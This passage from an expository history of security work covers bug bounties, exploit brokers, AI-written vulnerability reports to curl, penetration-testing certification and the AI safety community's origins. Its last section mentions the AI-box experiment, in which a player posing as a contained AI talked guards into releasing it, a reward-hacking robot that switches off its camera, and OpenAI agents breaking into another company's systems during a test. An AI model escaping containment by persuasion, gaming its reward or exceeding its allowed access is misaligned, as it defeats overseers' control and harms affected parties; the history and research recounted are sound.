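Most vendors still paid nothing. At a conference in Vancouver in March 2009, Miller, Dino Dai Zovi and Alex Sotirov announced "No More Free Bugs" and held up a cardboard sign with the slogan. They argued that vendors paid their own staff and consultants to find flaws, so outsiders should not do the same work for free. Miller had written in 2007 about selling an exploit for a Linux program to a US government agency for $50,000, a hundred times what Mozilla paid.

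The slogan went against rain forest puppy's advice not to ask vendors for money. When a vendor publishes a price list, payment looks less like extortion because the researcher does not have to threaten anyone. Google began paying for flaws in its Chrome browser in January 2010, and Facebook started a program in 2011. Microsoft held out until 2013, when Katie Moussouris helped persuade it to offer up to $100,000 for new methods of attack.

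HackerOne and Bugcrowd, which both started in 2012, turned bounties into a service. Each client publishes a list of the systems hackers may test and the amounts it will pay. Hackers submit reports, and the platform's staff can weed out duplicates and errors before the client decides how much to pay for each one. *The platformization of cybersecurity*, a study of these companies, describes them as making money from their position between hackers and clients. Clients usually promise not to sue people who follow their published rules, so a teenager could legally test a bank's website, when similar hacking in 1990 would have risked prosecution.

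### Brokers and government buyers

Brokers offered more money. In 2012 a broker in Bangkok known as the Grugq gave *Forbes* a list of what government buyers would pay: $5,000 to $30,000 for an exploit against Adobe's document reader, and $100,000 to $250,000 for one against Apple's iPhone software. He took a 15 percent commission. In 2015 another broker, Zerodium, offered $1 million for a way to take over an iPhone remotely, and in November it announced that a team had won the money.

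Vendors pay bounties so they can fix flaws, but a spy agency that buys an exploit needs the vendor not to learn of the flaw, so that the exploit keeps working. Some brokers therefore pay in installments and stop if a patch comes out. This gives the seller a reason to stay silent for months while users of the product remain exposed.

Governments have legitimate uses for exploits, such as getting into a terrorist's phone, but a seller can rarely check how the buyer uses one. In July 2015 an intruder published the internal files of Hacking Team, an Italian company that sold spying software to governments. The files showed that the company had customers in Sudan and Ethiopia and had paid a Russian researcher about $45,000 for an exploit. Exploits that a government keeps secret can also leak. Someone leaked NSA tools in April 2017, and a month later criminals used one to spread WannaCry, a program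 that locked up computers in British hospitals. Microsoft had released a patch for the flaw in March, but the NSA had reportedly known about the flaw for years.

The US government reviews the vulnerabilities it holds to decide which to report to vendors, and in 2017 it published the rules for that review. The rules do not prevent people from stealing exploits and selling them. Peter Williams formerly ran a unit of the defense contractor L3Harris that developed exploits for the United States and its allies. In October 2025 he pleaded guilty to stealing at least eight of the unit's exploit components and selling them to a Russian broker.

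Bounties can attract reports without matching the brokers' prices. Selling to a broker requires a reliable exploit for a valuable target, and most flaws are in things like company websites, which a spy agency would not pay $100,000 to break into. Many hackers also prefer a buyer who will fix the flaw. But vendors usually offer less than brokers for the few flaws that governments want most.

### Hack the Pentagon

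In the spring of 2016, the Defense Department ran the federal government's first bug bounty. It hired HackerOne to run the program and opened five public websites to registered hackers. The first report came in after 13 minutes. Six hours later there were nearly 200, according to HackerOne's chief executive, Mickos, in *What Was It Like To Hack the Pentagon?*.

The Department of Defense counted 1,410 participants and 1,189 reports, of which it judged 138, or 12 percent, to be valid and unique. The program cost $150,000. About half of that went to hackers, an average of roughly $540 per valid report. The highest-paid participant received $15,000 for several flaws, according to Claims Journal (2016).

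The department estimated that an outside firm would have charged more than $1 million for a comparable audit. USDS's *Identifying Security Vulnerabilities in Department of Defense Websites*, an account by the government technology team that helped run the program, adds that earlier penetration tests had missed these 138 flaws. The department fixed all of them. The saving is less certain, because nobody commissioned the audit and the estimate came from officials who wanted to expand the program. A good audit also reports which parts it checked and found sound, whereas a bounty produces only a list of flaws, so the client can't tell whether anyone examined the rest.

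Some hackers worried that the department wanted their personal details for a database of hackers, and USDS found that using an outside platform, HackerOne, eased those fears. Registration included background checks, so the bounty was not open to everyone. Later in 2016 the department published a policy that let people legally report flaws in its public websites at any time, without pay. The policy probably mattered more than the prizes, because a bounty that lasts a few weeks does not help someone who notices a flaw after it ends.

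### Who pays for the searching

Of the 1,410 people who registered for Hack the Pentagon, a little over 250 submitted anything. The rest earned nothing, and neither did the 1,051 reports that failed to qualify. Ryan Ellis and Yuan Stevens (2022) criticize this arrangement in *Bounty Everything*, a study for the research institute Data & Society. They describe bounty hunting as piecework. Hunters are paid per flaw, on terms that each company sets, without the job security or access that its own security staff have. The study draws on more than 40 interviews, according to the event page of SIWPS, the Columbia University institute that hosted its launch.

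The Pentagon's figures show roughly how much risk moves to the hackers. If each of the 1,189 reports took five hours, the hackers worked 5,945 hours and averaged about $12.60 an hour, not counting those who found nothing. At a consultant's rate of $150 an hour, the same time would have cost about $890,000. Much of the saving would then come from work that the department did not pay for. Some of that work was wasted, though, because several hackers reported the same flaw, a duplication that an audit firm would have avoided.

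Bug bounty programs usually pay only the first person to report a flaw, and hunters cannot know whether someone else is already writing up the same one. Some hunters therefore look for less serious flaws, which pay less but are easier to find, according to Computer Weekly's *Why bug bounty schemes have not led to secure software*. That may be sensible for a hunter who needs the income, but it gives the client less help with the flaws that matter most.

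The platforms reply that people choose this work and that the good ones earn well. Slashdot's *Crowdsourcing the Hunt For Software Bugs is a Booming Business*, which summarizes a 2018 article in *MIT Technology Review*, gives HackerOne's figures. About 12 percent of its users made $20,000 or more a year, and around 3 percent made over $100,000. These percentages must describe a much smaller group of active hunters than the more than 200,000 users registered at the time. Twelve percent of 200,000 is 24,000 people, who together would have earned at least $480 million a year, many times what HackerOne had paid out since it was founded.

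In 2020, HackerOne claimed a community of more than 600,000 hackers. When CSO, a trade magazine, pressed the company on that figure, co-founder Alex Rice said that 9,650 users had submitted reports, less than 2 percent of the total. Critics also objected to private bounty programs that forbid hunters to publish what they find, even when the client leaves a flaw unfixed. @stake's consultants had accepted similar terms from Microsoft, but unlike bounty hunters, they received salaries.

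*Bug Hunters' Perspectives on the Challenges and Benefits of the Bug Bounty Ecosystem* (2023) surveyed and interviewed bug hunters, who named money and the chance to learn as the main benefits of bounty programs, and unresponsive companies and disputes as the main problems. Reputation was among their weakest motives. This may be a real change, since L0pht had complained bitterly when Microsoft did not credit it, but the study could not easily reach people who had tried bounties and given up.

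Ellis and Stevens are right about who bears the risk, and HackerOne's percentages do not refute their point. But many hunters would not otherwise have had a salaried job. Bounties are open to people without a degree, a visa or a contact at the company, and a few hundred dollars goes further in some countries than in the United States. The arrangement is hardest to defend when a large company uses bounties instead of hiring enough security staff.

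### AI-written reports and the end of curl's bounty

Paying only for valid reports discourages bad ones as long as a report takes effort to write. AI models let people produce a long, convincing report in minutes, but the recipient still had to check whether it was true.

The best-documented case is curl, a free program and software library for transferring data over the internet. Daniel Stenberg founded the project almost thirty years ago and works on it full time. In *The pressure*, he estimates that curl has perhaps thirty billion installations, in phones, cars, televisions and much else. Its bounty began in April 2019 and paid over $100,000 for 87 confirmed vulnerabilities, with money from a charitable fund called the Internet Bug Bounty.

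The share of reports that described a real vulnerability fell from more than 15 percent to below 5 percent in 2025. Stenberg added a form that asked people whether they had used AI, but according to LWN, a news site about free software, they stopped admitting it after three or four reports. People he banned could open new accounts the next day. Public ridicule helped somewhat. He ended the bounty on January 31, 2026, hoping to remove the incentive to send "made up lies".

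The reports then became both better and more frequent. In April, Stenberg (2026) wrote in *High-Quality Chaos* that the share of reports confirmed as vulnerabilities had returned to 15 or 16 percent, although almost every reporter now used AI. By May, curl was receiving 400 to 500 reports for every 100 it had received in 2024, up from somewhat more than 200 in 2025. At the shares Stenberg gives, that means about 15 real vulnerabilities in 2024, perhaps 10 in 2025 and around 70 in 2026. After a year of reports that mostly wasted its time, the team now had many real flaws to fix.

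It is hard to tell how much ending the payments improved the reports, because AI models were improving in the same months. Money was not the whole cause of the earlier trouble, since HackerOne's figures showed no comparable rise in reports at other free software projects that paid bounties, such as Ruby and Rails. Google, however, was still paying for reports of flaws in its own open-source software when it suspended that bounty on October 1, 2026. *Google Suspends Open-Source Bug Bounty Due to AI Vulnerability Reports* (Poireault, 2026) quotes the company as saying that "the vast majority" of a growing number of automated submissions were not valid. Google had offered $100 to $31,337 per flaw, and at those prices it can make sense to send in dozens of guesses.

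The fund that had paid curl's bounties also stopped taking submissions in 2026. It had awarded more than $1.5 million since 2012, 80 percent of it for finding flaws and 20 percent for fixing them. HackerOne said AI had upset the balance between finding and fixing, according to Slashdot's *Internet Bug Bounty Pauses Payouts, Citing 'Expanding Discovery' From AI-Assisted Research*. As a result, the volunteers behind Node.js, a widely used system for running web software, paused their bounty program. Node.js' *Security Bug Bounty Program Paused Due to Loss of Funding* explains that they had no money of their own to continue it.

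HackerOne's explanation fits curl well. Spending most of the money on skilled searchers made sense when they were scarce. Now there is a shortage of people who can check a report and write a correct patch, and Stenberg has asked the companies that depend on curl to help pay for more of them. In *The pressure* he wrote that his wife had become worried about his working hours. The team accepted no vulnerability reports in July and resumed on August 3, according to the Russian news item *curl возобновляет приём отчётов об уязвимостях после месячного перерыва* (2026).

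The break did not last. During one stretch in October, curl received about ten reports a day, according to Stenberg (2026), in *[Daniel's week] October 24, 2026*. Opponents of AI advised Stenberg to ignore anything a model had written. He answered in *ignore the slop* (2026) that the reports were typically accurate, though much too wordy, and that ignoring a real flaw would leave curl's users vulnerable.

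Since October 26, the curl project has asked people to report vulnerabilities of low or medium severity in public, before a patch exists, and has kept only the serious ones private. Stenberg (2026), in *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open*, admits that this gives attackers slightly more time to exploit them, but he hopes outsiders will help check the reports and fixes. The project made the change because it could no longer keep up with the reports in private, whereas hackers in the 1990s published flaws to put pressure on vendors that ignored them.

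Anthropic, an AI company, has since begun reporting vulnerabilities through a free scanning service that the curl team joined. On November 5 it sent the team 45 claimed vulnerabilities in a single email. The team confirmed five, all of low severity, and classed 36 as ordinary bugs and three as not bugs. It found that the remaining report had the problem backward, and that the suggested patch would have created the flaw the report described. Stenberg (2026), in *curl on OSS-Scanner*, considered the reports high quality but "way too eager" to call a bug a vulnerability. Nearly two weeks after the email, eleven of the bugs were still unfixed, and he was wondering whether curl should stay in the program.

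## Penetration testing becomes a certified occupation

Clients pay for a penetration test whether or not it finds anything, unlike a bug bounty, so they have to judge beforehand whether the tester is any good. Exams, titles and accreditation schemes developed in response, mostly after 2000, though people were being paid to break into systems long before that.

### From tiger teams to a public method

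In the 1960s, time-sharing computers began to let several people use one machine at once from separate terminals, so one person's program might read another's data. *Mathematics, Technology, and Trust* (MacKenzie and Pottinger, 1997) describes how the problem became clear at a 1967 conference, where Bernard Peters of the National Security Agency warned that programs "must be considered to be hostile". The RAND Corporation, a research institute, had already broken into some early systems for the government.

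People called such groups tiger teams. *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972), a panel's report for the US Air Force, noted that no known tiger team had ever failed. The panel still thought their value "questionable". Results depended heavily on who was in the team, and fixing the flaws it found gave no assurance that there weren't others. If a team failed to get in, the Air Force would learn only that the system's security was "unknown". Clients who buy a test today face the same limitation.

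One team from the Air Force and MITRE attacked the time-sharing system Multics in the early 1970s. A Multics developer recalls on the website Multicians that the team handed him his own password on a slip of paper at a meeting. The System Development Corporation, a defense contractor, developed a method for this kind of work. Testers read a system's documentation, listed the flaws they suspected, ranked them by likelihood and seriousness, and tried the most promising first. *Michigan terminal system* describes students with no training in break-ins who followed the method and kept a record of every suspected flaw, confirmed or not, to show which areas they had checked.

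Hunt (2012), in *US Government Computer Penetration Programs and the Implications for Cyberwar*, credits the Defense Department with driving the development of these methods. The hackers of the 1990s therefore joined a trade that the military had started two decades earlier, though few of its methods had reached ordinary system administrators.

Dan Farmer of Sun Microsystems and Wietse Venema of Eindhoven University of Technology wrote for those administrators. Their paper, Farmer and Venema (1993), *Improving the Security of Your Site by Breaking Into it*, appeared on a newsgroup on December 2, 1993, four weeks after Bugtraq began. They told the reader to borrow an account at a friendly site and look at her own network from there. In their example, she first checks who is logged in to the target and finds a single user, who has been idle for a day and is unlikely to notice her. She then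 lists the directories the machine shares and finds one open to everybody. It contains the guest account's home directory, and by adding one small file there she can log in without a password. Every step uses services working as their designers intended, so the break-in doesn't require a programming error.

Farmer and Venema warned that anyone who tried their techniques on other people's machines without permission might face legal action. They also wrote SATAN, a program that automated much of the search for security weaknesses, and released it in 1995. Farmer, by then at Silicon Graphics, lost his job shortly before the release.

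### One engagement, step by step

Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) runs CHECK, a scheme that approves companies to test government and other important systems. A town council, for example, might hire one to test the website where residents pay local taxes. The *Assured CHECK Scheme Standard* (2024) sets out what these companies must do.

The two sides first agree on the scope, meaning which systems to test, which kinds of attacker to imitate and what types of test to run. The council officials responsible for the risk must take part. If they don't want anyone attacking the payment server, the testers must assess it some other way, such as by checking whether its software version has known flaws. The company must also warn the council that no test is free of risk, and agree on a realistic amount of time. Real attackers have no time limit, so a ten-day test can miss flaws that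 a patient one would find in three months.

The testers then get written permission. A useful authorization lists the systems, dates and methods, and gives the phone number of someone who can confirm it at any hour. If another company hosts the website, the testers may need that company's permission too.

During reconnaissance the testers gather what an outsider can learn, such as the addresses of the council's machines, the software they run and the names of staff. They then try to break in from outside, and also start from an ordinary employee's account to see whether they can gain more rights or move on to other machines. They stay in contact with the council throughout and discuss any new tool before using it. They must not deliberately damage anything, and they may take away only the sensitive data that the report needs. L0pht had no such rule when it used a client's voicemail to bargain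 with the client's executives.

Afterward the testers remove whatever they left on the system and write a report. It opens with a summary for non-technical readers and must list any restrictions the council imposed, so that nobody mistakes a partial test for a full one. The testers leave out passwords and personal details. The NCSC also wants neutral language, such as "allow list" instead of "white list". Once the council has made its repairs, the testers can repeat the attacks that worked. This retest catches the common case in which a fix blocks one route but leaves another open.

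The client normally decides who sees the report, but a CHECK contract must allow the testing company to give the NCSC a copy. The NCSC uses anonymized findings to identify national risks, according to *A buyer's guide to CHECK in 2025* (Cradduck, 2025), a post for the testing company Pen Test Partners. Both the client and the government therefore learn of the flaws, but the public still does not.

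### The arrest in Dallas County, Iowa

In September 2019 a sheriff jailed two testers, Gary De Mercurio and Justin Wynn, for doing a job their client had ordered. They worked for Coalfire, a Colorado security company, and the client was the Iowa Judicial Branch, which runs the state's courts. According to the Associated Press (2019), the $75,000 contract named the Dallas County Courthouse and described a physical test of buildings. KrebsOnSecurity (2020) reported that the testers were allowed to pose as staff, follow employees through doors and enter restricted areas, but not to force doors open or tamper with alarms.

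Soon after midnight on September 11, DeMercurio and Wynn found a courthouse door unlocked. They let it lock, then opened it again by pushing a plastic cutting board through the gap. The alarm went off, and they waited for the police, as their procedure required. They had a letter that described the job and listed state officials who could vouch for them. Their lawyer, Diaz (2026), writes in *Settlement in DeMercurio and Wynn v. Dallas County and Chad Leonard* that six officers checked their story and told them they were free to go. Sheriff Chad Leonard then arrived and arrested them.

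Leonard had some reasons for doubt. The men had used a tool on a locked door. He also believed they had tried to switch off the alarm, but Coalfire denied that they had. One official named in the letter did not answer the phone, and another said he did not think the men had permission to break in.

It was also unclear who could give permission. The state's courts used the building, but the county owned some of its contents and provided the security. A law firm that investigated for the court administration found the contract ambiguous. It thought the state could probably manage security in courtrooms, jury rooms and judges' chambers, but could not tell whether that authority covered the rest of the courthouse, the Associated Press reported in October. If the state had no authority over the front door, its letter could not authorize anyone to open it.

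The testers spent nearly 24 hours in jail and left on $100,000 bail. They faced charges of burglary and possessing burglary tools, which together carried up to seven years in prison, according to their statement, *De Mercurio and Wynn's Joint Statement on Settlement with Dallas County* (2026). Prosecutors reduced the charges to trespass, then dropped them on January 30, 2020. Coalfire's *Cybersecurity Testing Team Exonerated after Iowa Arrests* (2020) was more triumphant than the company's joint statement with the county attorney, which said only that further prosecution would not best serve justice and public safety.

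The two men sued the county and the sheriff. On January 21, 2026, more than six years after the arrest, they settled for $600,000, eight times the value of Coalfire's contract. They say the settlement confirms their work was authorized. A settlement does not decide that question, but the sum suggests the defendants did not expect to win cheaply. The Judicial Branch had ordered the test and then distanced itself from the testers, but Diaz wrote that it had legal immunity.

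In October 2019 the Iowa Supreme Court banned testers from breaking into courthouses or entering them outside business hours. It also required a lawyer to review every testing contract and gave sheriffs a say. De Mercurio and Wynn argue that restrictions like these create "blind spots". They are right about the ban on entry outside business hours, since burglars are likely to break in when a courthouse is closed. Contract review is harder to object to, because it addresses the mistake that put them in jail.

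Coalfire's chief executive, Tom McAndrew, said the company would probably insist on informing the police before future tests of public buildings. Warning the police makes it harder to test their response, but lowers the risk that a deputy shoots someone. Chris Nickerson, who founded another testing company, blamed poor planning by companies like Coalfire. He said someone should have asked whether the city, the state and the building's owner all agreed to the test.

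### Rules that require testing

Many companies buy penetration tests because someone else requires them. Visa, Mastercard and other card companies back the PCI Security Standards Council, which writes the security rules for businesses that handle card payments. Those businesses agree to the rules in their contracts with banks. One rule, reproduced in WithPCI's *11.4.3 External penetration testing is performed*, requires a test from outside the network at least once every 12 months and after any significant change to the system. The tester can be an employee or an outside company, but must be qualified and organizationally independent. Companies that process card data for others must also test every six months whether the part of the network that holds card data is isolated from the rest, according to the PCI Security Standards Council (2025).

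Small shops often don't need a penetration test. According to CompliancePoint's *PCI DSS v4.0 Vulnerability Scanning and Penetration Testing Requirements*, a merchant who only types card numbers into a payment company's web page, on an isolated computer, fills in a shorter questionnaire that doesn't require one.

The payment card rules require penetration testers to be "qualified" but do not require any particular certificate. The PCI Security Standards Council's *Penetration Testing Guidance* (2015) lists OSCP, CEH, CREST and CHECK among its examples. The rules created a large market for penetration testing and left buyers to decide which qualifications testers need.

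The British government set stricter requirements. Public bodies must use CHECK companies to test systems that hold classified data. Every tester needs security clearance and a title from the UK Cyber Security Council, the profession's self-regulatory body, and must pass a recognized technical exam every three years to keep the title. According to The Cyber Scheme's *Transition of CTL and CTM qualifications*, team leaders without a title by March 31, 2025 lost their eligibility, while other team members had another year to get one. The Cyber Scheme's *Becoming a CHECK Provider* says that a company that wants to join must submit two recent test reports by a proposed team leader, so the NCSC can judge actual work as well as exam results.

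CREST, a British nonprofit founded around 2006, accredits testing companies and runs some of the exams that CHECK accepts. CREST's *Code of Conduct* (2024) covers competence, clients' interests, ethics and sanctions. In the United States, the Defense Department has required many of its security staff to hold certificates since the mid-2000s, and its approved lists include CISSP and CEH.

### What the certificates examine

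| Credential | What the holder must show | Who asks for it | Criminal record |
|---|---|---|---|
| CHECK team leader | Practice and record: a technical exam plus a senior professional title | UK government, for classified systems | Government vetting; no automatic bar |
| CREST exams | Knowledge and practice, depending on the level | CHECK and some private clients | A code of conduct; vetting depends on the client |
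| CISSP | Knowledge and record: a broad exam and five years' work, or four with some qualifications | Employers; US Defense Department for some jobs | Applicants must disclose it; ISC2 reviews each case |
| CEH | Knowledge: 125 multiple-choice questions, with an optional practical exam | Employers; US Defense Department for some jobs | Candidates promise to use their skills lawfully |
| OSCP | Practice: almost 24 hours of attacking machines, then a written report | Mainly employers of testers | An identity check, but no vetting like CHECK's |

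The five credentials certify different kinds of people. CISSP, awarded by the association ISC2, suits someone who manages security and may never have broken into anything. CEH (Certified Ethical Hacker) mostly tests whether a candidate knows about attacks. OSCP, from the training company OffSec, comes closest to what hackers respected in the 1990s, because candidates have to break into machines and explain how they did it. But exam machines always have a way in, and since a real client's system might not, part of a tester's skill is knowing when to stop.

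ISC2 has long asked applicants about more than convictions. Its questions have included whether they had ever been involved with criminal hackers and whether they had used an alias or pseudonym. Most members of L0pht would have had to answer yes to at least one of these. A yes prompts a review, not an automatic refusal, but the questions were clearly aimed at people from the hacker scene. Tanczer interviewed security experts in industry for a study of hackers and found that they distinguished acceptable hackers from outsiders by identity and behavior as well as skill.

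The OSCP would be the easiest credential for someone with Mark Abene's criminal record to get, but it would not have got Abene past @stake's background check.

### Leaked exam notes and tests for auditors

In August 2020, files about two CREST exams turned up on the public sites GitHub and Dropbox, bearing the name of NCC Group, a large British testing company. The Pwnie Awards, which celebrate the security field's successes and embarrassments, nominated the company for "most epic fail" and joked that it had "streamlined the certification process" (*The 2020 Pwnie Nominee For Most Epic Fail*, 2020).

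CREST hired an investigator from outside the security industry, who interviewed 22 people. He found concerning content in 25 of about 400 files, including "brain dumps", which are notes candidates wrote after an exam. In August 2021, CREST concluded that NCC employees and candidates had broken its code of conduct and their confidentiality promises on two occasions between 2012 and 2014. It held NCC "vicariously responsible" and imposed new requirements but did not expel the company, according to Muncaster (2021), in *CREST Concludes Investigation and Responds to NCC Group Exam Leak Scandal*.

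NCC Group (2021) stressed that the investigator found no evidence that the company knew of the activity, or that any candidate had gained an unfair advantage. The second finding is less reassuring than it sounds, because the exams were at least six years old by the time anyone looked, and the notes on the questions had no obvious purpose other than to help the next candidate.

CREST's structure did not help its credibility. The chair of its British arm, Mark Turner, was a director at NCC, though he took no part in the inquiry. The panel that considered the investigator's findings was drawn from CREST's executive, which the accredited companies elect. The Register's *We'd love to report on the outcome of the CREST exam cheatsheet* (2021) quotes one person in the field who hoped CREST would not "brush it away". CREST declined to publish the full report because it had promised witnesses confidentiality.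 Witnesses might well have stayed silent without that promise, but outsiders had to trust that a body that certifies other people's competence had itself acted properly, without seeing the full report.

When testing is compulsory, a company that wants only a document for its auditor has no reason to pay for a tester who will find a lot. Affordable Pentesting, for example, advertises AI-driven tests that humans check, with "audit-ready reports" and retesting, typically within 48 hours. A quick, cheap test may be adequate for a small website. But an advertisement can't show how thorough the work is, and the buyer often can't tell either, because a short list of flaws could mean a secure system or a superficial test.

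CHECK deals with part of this. If a client asks for a test that the company knows will not help, the company must explain why and suggest an alternative. If the client insists, the company must record its advice and the client's decision in the report, which the NCSC can read. The card rules leave more to the judgment of whoever reviews the merchant's paperwork.

Nobody seems to have published a good comparison of how many flaws certified and uncertified testers find. Such a study would not be hard to design. Both groups would get the same number of days to test the same system, with flaws planted in it, and the judges would not know who wrote each report. The Pentagon's 2016 bounty did better than earlier penetration tests, but it used more than a thousand hackers, while the earlier tests used much smaller teams. Practical exams probably filter out people who can't do the work at all, but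 it is unknown whether a tester with three certificates is better than one with none and ten years of published findings.

### The size of the workforce

ISC2 estimated in 2024 that 5.5 million people worldwide worked in cybersecurity, almost the same number as the year before, and that another 4.8 million were needed. The shortage estimate needs caution because it reflects how many people organizations say they need, not how many jobs they are advertising, and because ISC2 sells certificates to people who want those jobs. ISC2 left the shortage out of its 2025 study. In the narrower occupation of information security analyst, the US Bureau of Labor Statistics counted about 183,000 people in 2024, with median pay of roughly $125,000. Penetration testers are only a small part of the cybersecurity workforce.

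In ISC2's 2021 survey of people in the field, 86 percent had at least a bachelor's degree, though ISC2 probably reaches certified professionals more easily than others. About 47 percent came from information technology jobs, 17 percent from unrelated careers, and 15 percent through a security course. Another 15 percent started by exploring the subject on their own.

That last group is the closest thing to a count of people from the hacker scene, but it is a rough one, since it would include someone who had read a textbook at home. The scene was too small to staff an industry. If all of the roughly 5,000 hackers of 1990 had taken security jobs, they would make up less than 0.1 percent of today's security workforce. They influenced the industry through tools, methods and the companies they founded.

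### Whether testers should need a license

In most countries anyone can sell penetration tests. Brian Honan, an Irish security consultant, told Muncaster that this leaves nobody accountable. Other professions can censure people or force them to stop working, he said, and security should have something similar. CREST can expel a member, but an expelled company can keep testing for clients that don't require CREST membership. Clients have trouble judging the work, and a bad tester can crash a hospital's computers or leave a way in for an attacker.

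In January 2026 The Cyber Scheme (2026), which examines testers, asked Parliament to move a little in this direction. Its proposed amendments to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill would add the UK Cyber Security Council's titles to the law with the phrase "have regard to". This is much weaker than a license, since an organization could consider the titles and then hire someone without one. The Cyber Scheme also stands to benefit, because more demand for titles means more candidates for its exams.

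Singapore has gone further. Since 2022, selling penetration tests there without a license has been a crime punishable by up to two years in prison. Companies and freelancers that offer the service need a license, but their employees do not. The regulator considers whether the people running the business are fit to do so, taking into account any convictions for dishonesty.

Opponents can point out that a license would not stop criminals, who will not apply for one. It would mainly restrict honest people, especially those who taught themselves, can't afford the exams or have an old conviction. The law would also need to define testing narrowly enough to exclude a volunteer who checks free software or a student who reports a flaw to a bounty program. A license would not have kept De Mercurio and Wynn out of jail, because the doubt was about their client's authority to approve the test.

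The case for making every tester pass an exam is weak because nobody has shown that certified testers find more vulnerabilities. Licensing companies, as Singapore does, needs less evidence to justify it because the regulator doesn't have to decide who is a good hacker. It can check whether a company has insurance, protects its clients' data and gets permission from the right people.

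## AI safety: from online forums to jobs at AI companies

Hackers could prove that a flaw was real by running an exploit. The people who started the AI safety community around 2000 had only arguments, because they were worried about machines that nobody had built yet, and most AI researchers ignored them for about fifteen years.

### Ideas and recruits from the forums

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught writer on AI, co-founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), in 2000. At first he wanted to speed up the creation of machines smarter than people. He soon came to believe that such a machine could destroy humanity if its goals were wrong, and the institute turned to preventing that.

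Yudkowsky also ran SL4, a mailing list about the far future of technology. Some subscribers thought people could contain a dangerous AI by sealing it in a computer and talking to it only through text. In 2002 Yudkowsky offered to play the AI in a text chat while a skeptic played the guard. Two skeptics tried it, and both let the AI out. Because his rules kept the conversations secret, other subscribers had only the players' word for the result and could not judge whether a better guard would have kept the AI in. Bugtraq subscribers, by contrast, could test Peter Shipley's xterm exploit on their own machines.

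In 2006 Yudkowsky began writing for Overcoming Bias, a blog about errors in reasoning, alongside the economist Robin Hanson. In 2009 he moved to LessWrong, a new forum where readers could publish their own posts and vote on other people's. *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, an article in the AI publication Transformer, reports that many prominent researchers say his essays or his Harry Potter fan fiction helped bring them into the field. The forums supplied ideas and recruits, but little money and no academic standing.

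*Artificial Intelligence Safety and Cybersecurity* (2016) credits Roman Yampolskiy, a university computer scientist, with coining the field's name, "AI safety", in 2010. It reports that people at first dismissed the subject as "science fiction or pseudoscience".

### Academic standing, money and access to models

Nick Bostrom, a philosopher at Oxford, made the worry easier to explain. In a 2003 paper he imagined a very capable machine whose only goal is to make paperclips. It uses up everything within reach, including people, without any malice. His book *Superintelligence* (2014) brought the argument to a much wider audience, including Elon Musk. In 2016 Stuart Russell, who co-wrote the standard AI textbook, opened a research center on the problem at Berkeley, so a student could now work on AI safety under a well-known professor.

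In January 2015, AI researchers met at a conference in Puerto Rico to discuss the technology's dangers. A second conference, held two years later at Asilomar in California, produced a set of principles that several thousand AI researchers signed, according to *Activism by the AI Community* (2020). Between the two, researchers at Google, OpenAI and two universities published *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016). *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) describes this paper as the step that turned philosophical concerns into a technical agenda. It set out five problems, including reward hacking, where a system earns a high score without doing what its designers wanted. For example, a cleaning robot rewarded for seeing no dirt could switch off its camera. This gave the field something closer to a hacker's exploit, because researchers could build small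 systems that misbehaved in this way and others could repeat the experiment.

Much of the money for AI safety came from effective altruism, a movement that tries to find how people can do the most good with their donations and careers. The movement's largest AI safety funder was Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving. In 2017 it pledged $30 million to OpenAI, then a nonprofit, and one of Open Philanthropy's leaders joined OpenAI's board.

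AI companies gave safety researchers salaries and access to models. DeepMind, founded in 2010, offered more time and equipment for safety work than universities could. OpenAI followed in 2015, and several of its former employees founded Anthropic in 2021. Access became more important as models grew. By 2025, training a leading model took more than 100,000 specialized chips, and its developer usually kept the model's inner workings private. David Krueger, an AI professor at the University of Montreal, told Transformer that many researchers feel they have to work in industry to study the best models. But some employees reported having little more access than academics.

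Training programs made it easier to enter AI safety. MATS, which started in 2021, pairs people early in their careers with experienced mentors. Applications rose about twentyfold in three years, and MATS is now nearly as hard to get into as Harvard. By contrast, hackers in the 1990s showed what they could do by posting on Bugtraq, without anyone selecting them first.

Governments got involved last, with Britain setting up an AI safety institute in 2023 and the United States soon doing the same. Both institutes gave the field official standing, and Britain's also brought public money and tested unreleased models. Paul Christiano's career included most of these stages. He worked at OpenAI, founded the nonprofit Alignment Research Center, and then became head of safety at the American institute.

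### A study of the field's culture

Shazeda Ahmed and four colleagues at Princeton CITP, a technology policy center, studied how this community recruits people and produces knowledge. They called it an "epistemic community", meaning a group with shared values and shared ways of deciding what is true. They examined four sites:

- Web forums and career advice bring in students and tell them which jobs matter.
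- AI forecasting estimates when dangerous systems might arrive, which makes the work feel urgent.
- Safety research often appears on the forums first, where other members quickly build on it.
- Prize competitions pay for ideas. In September 2022, for instance, the FTX Future Fund offered up to $1.5 million for arguments that would change its estimates of AI risk.

These activities reinforce one another. The study describes a hypothetical student who reads *Superintelligence* with a campus group, takes a job building language models in order to reduce the risk, and spends her evenings reading safety papers on the forums. People like her bring the community's ideas into companies, universities and government.

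Ahmed described the recruits in *AI Safety with Shazeda Ahmed*, an episode of the philosophy podcast Overthink. Most had studied computer science, engineering, mathematics or statistics, and some philosophy or physics, and they had read the same few books. When her team began in 2022, the community was fairly small but "very well funded". It kept growing after the Future Fund's money disappeared that November, when the cryptocurrency exchange behind the fund went bankrupt.

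Hackers also got shared reading, friends and job contacts from Bugtraq and DEF CON, and they were still right about the flaws in Windows. A study of how people came to share a belief cannot show whether the belief is true. Ahmed also called the community's fears speculative. That criticism has held up less well than her account of the community's culture, because in July 2026 OpenAI's agents broke into another company's systems during a test.

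### The charge of insularity

*Whose Safety?* (2026), a critique of the field's treatment of race, calls AI safety "dynamic, yet insular", with its own vocabulary and sources, and notes that it developed mainly outside universities. Transformer gives the fullest account of this insularity. It reports that researchers and funders are concentrated in London and the San Francisco Bay Area, where many share offices and friends and some live together or date. Coefficient Giving has put more than $205 million into work on advanced AI since January 2024. It is also Transformer's main funder, which gave Transformer some reason to go easy on the field, though it mostly did not.

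The AI Alignment Forum, a more selective offshoot of LessWrong, requires newcomers to earn "significant trust" from existing members, which they can do by posting good work on LessWrong. Its moderators say that a job in the field is not enough, so even a professor who has published on the subject for years may first have to build a reputation online.

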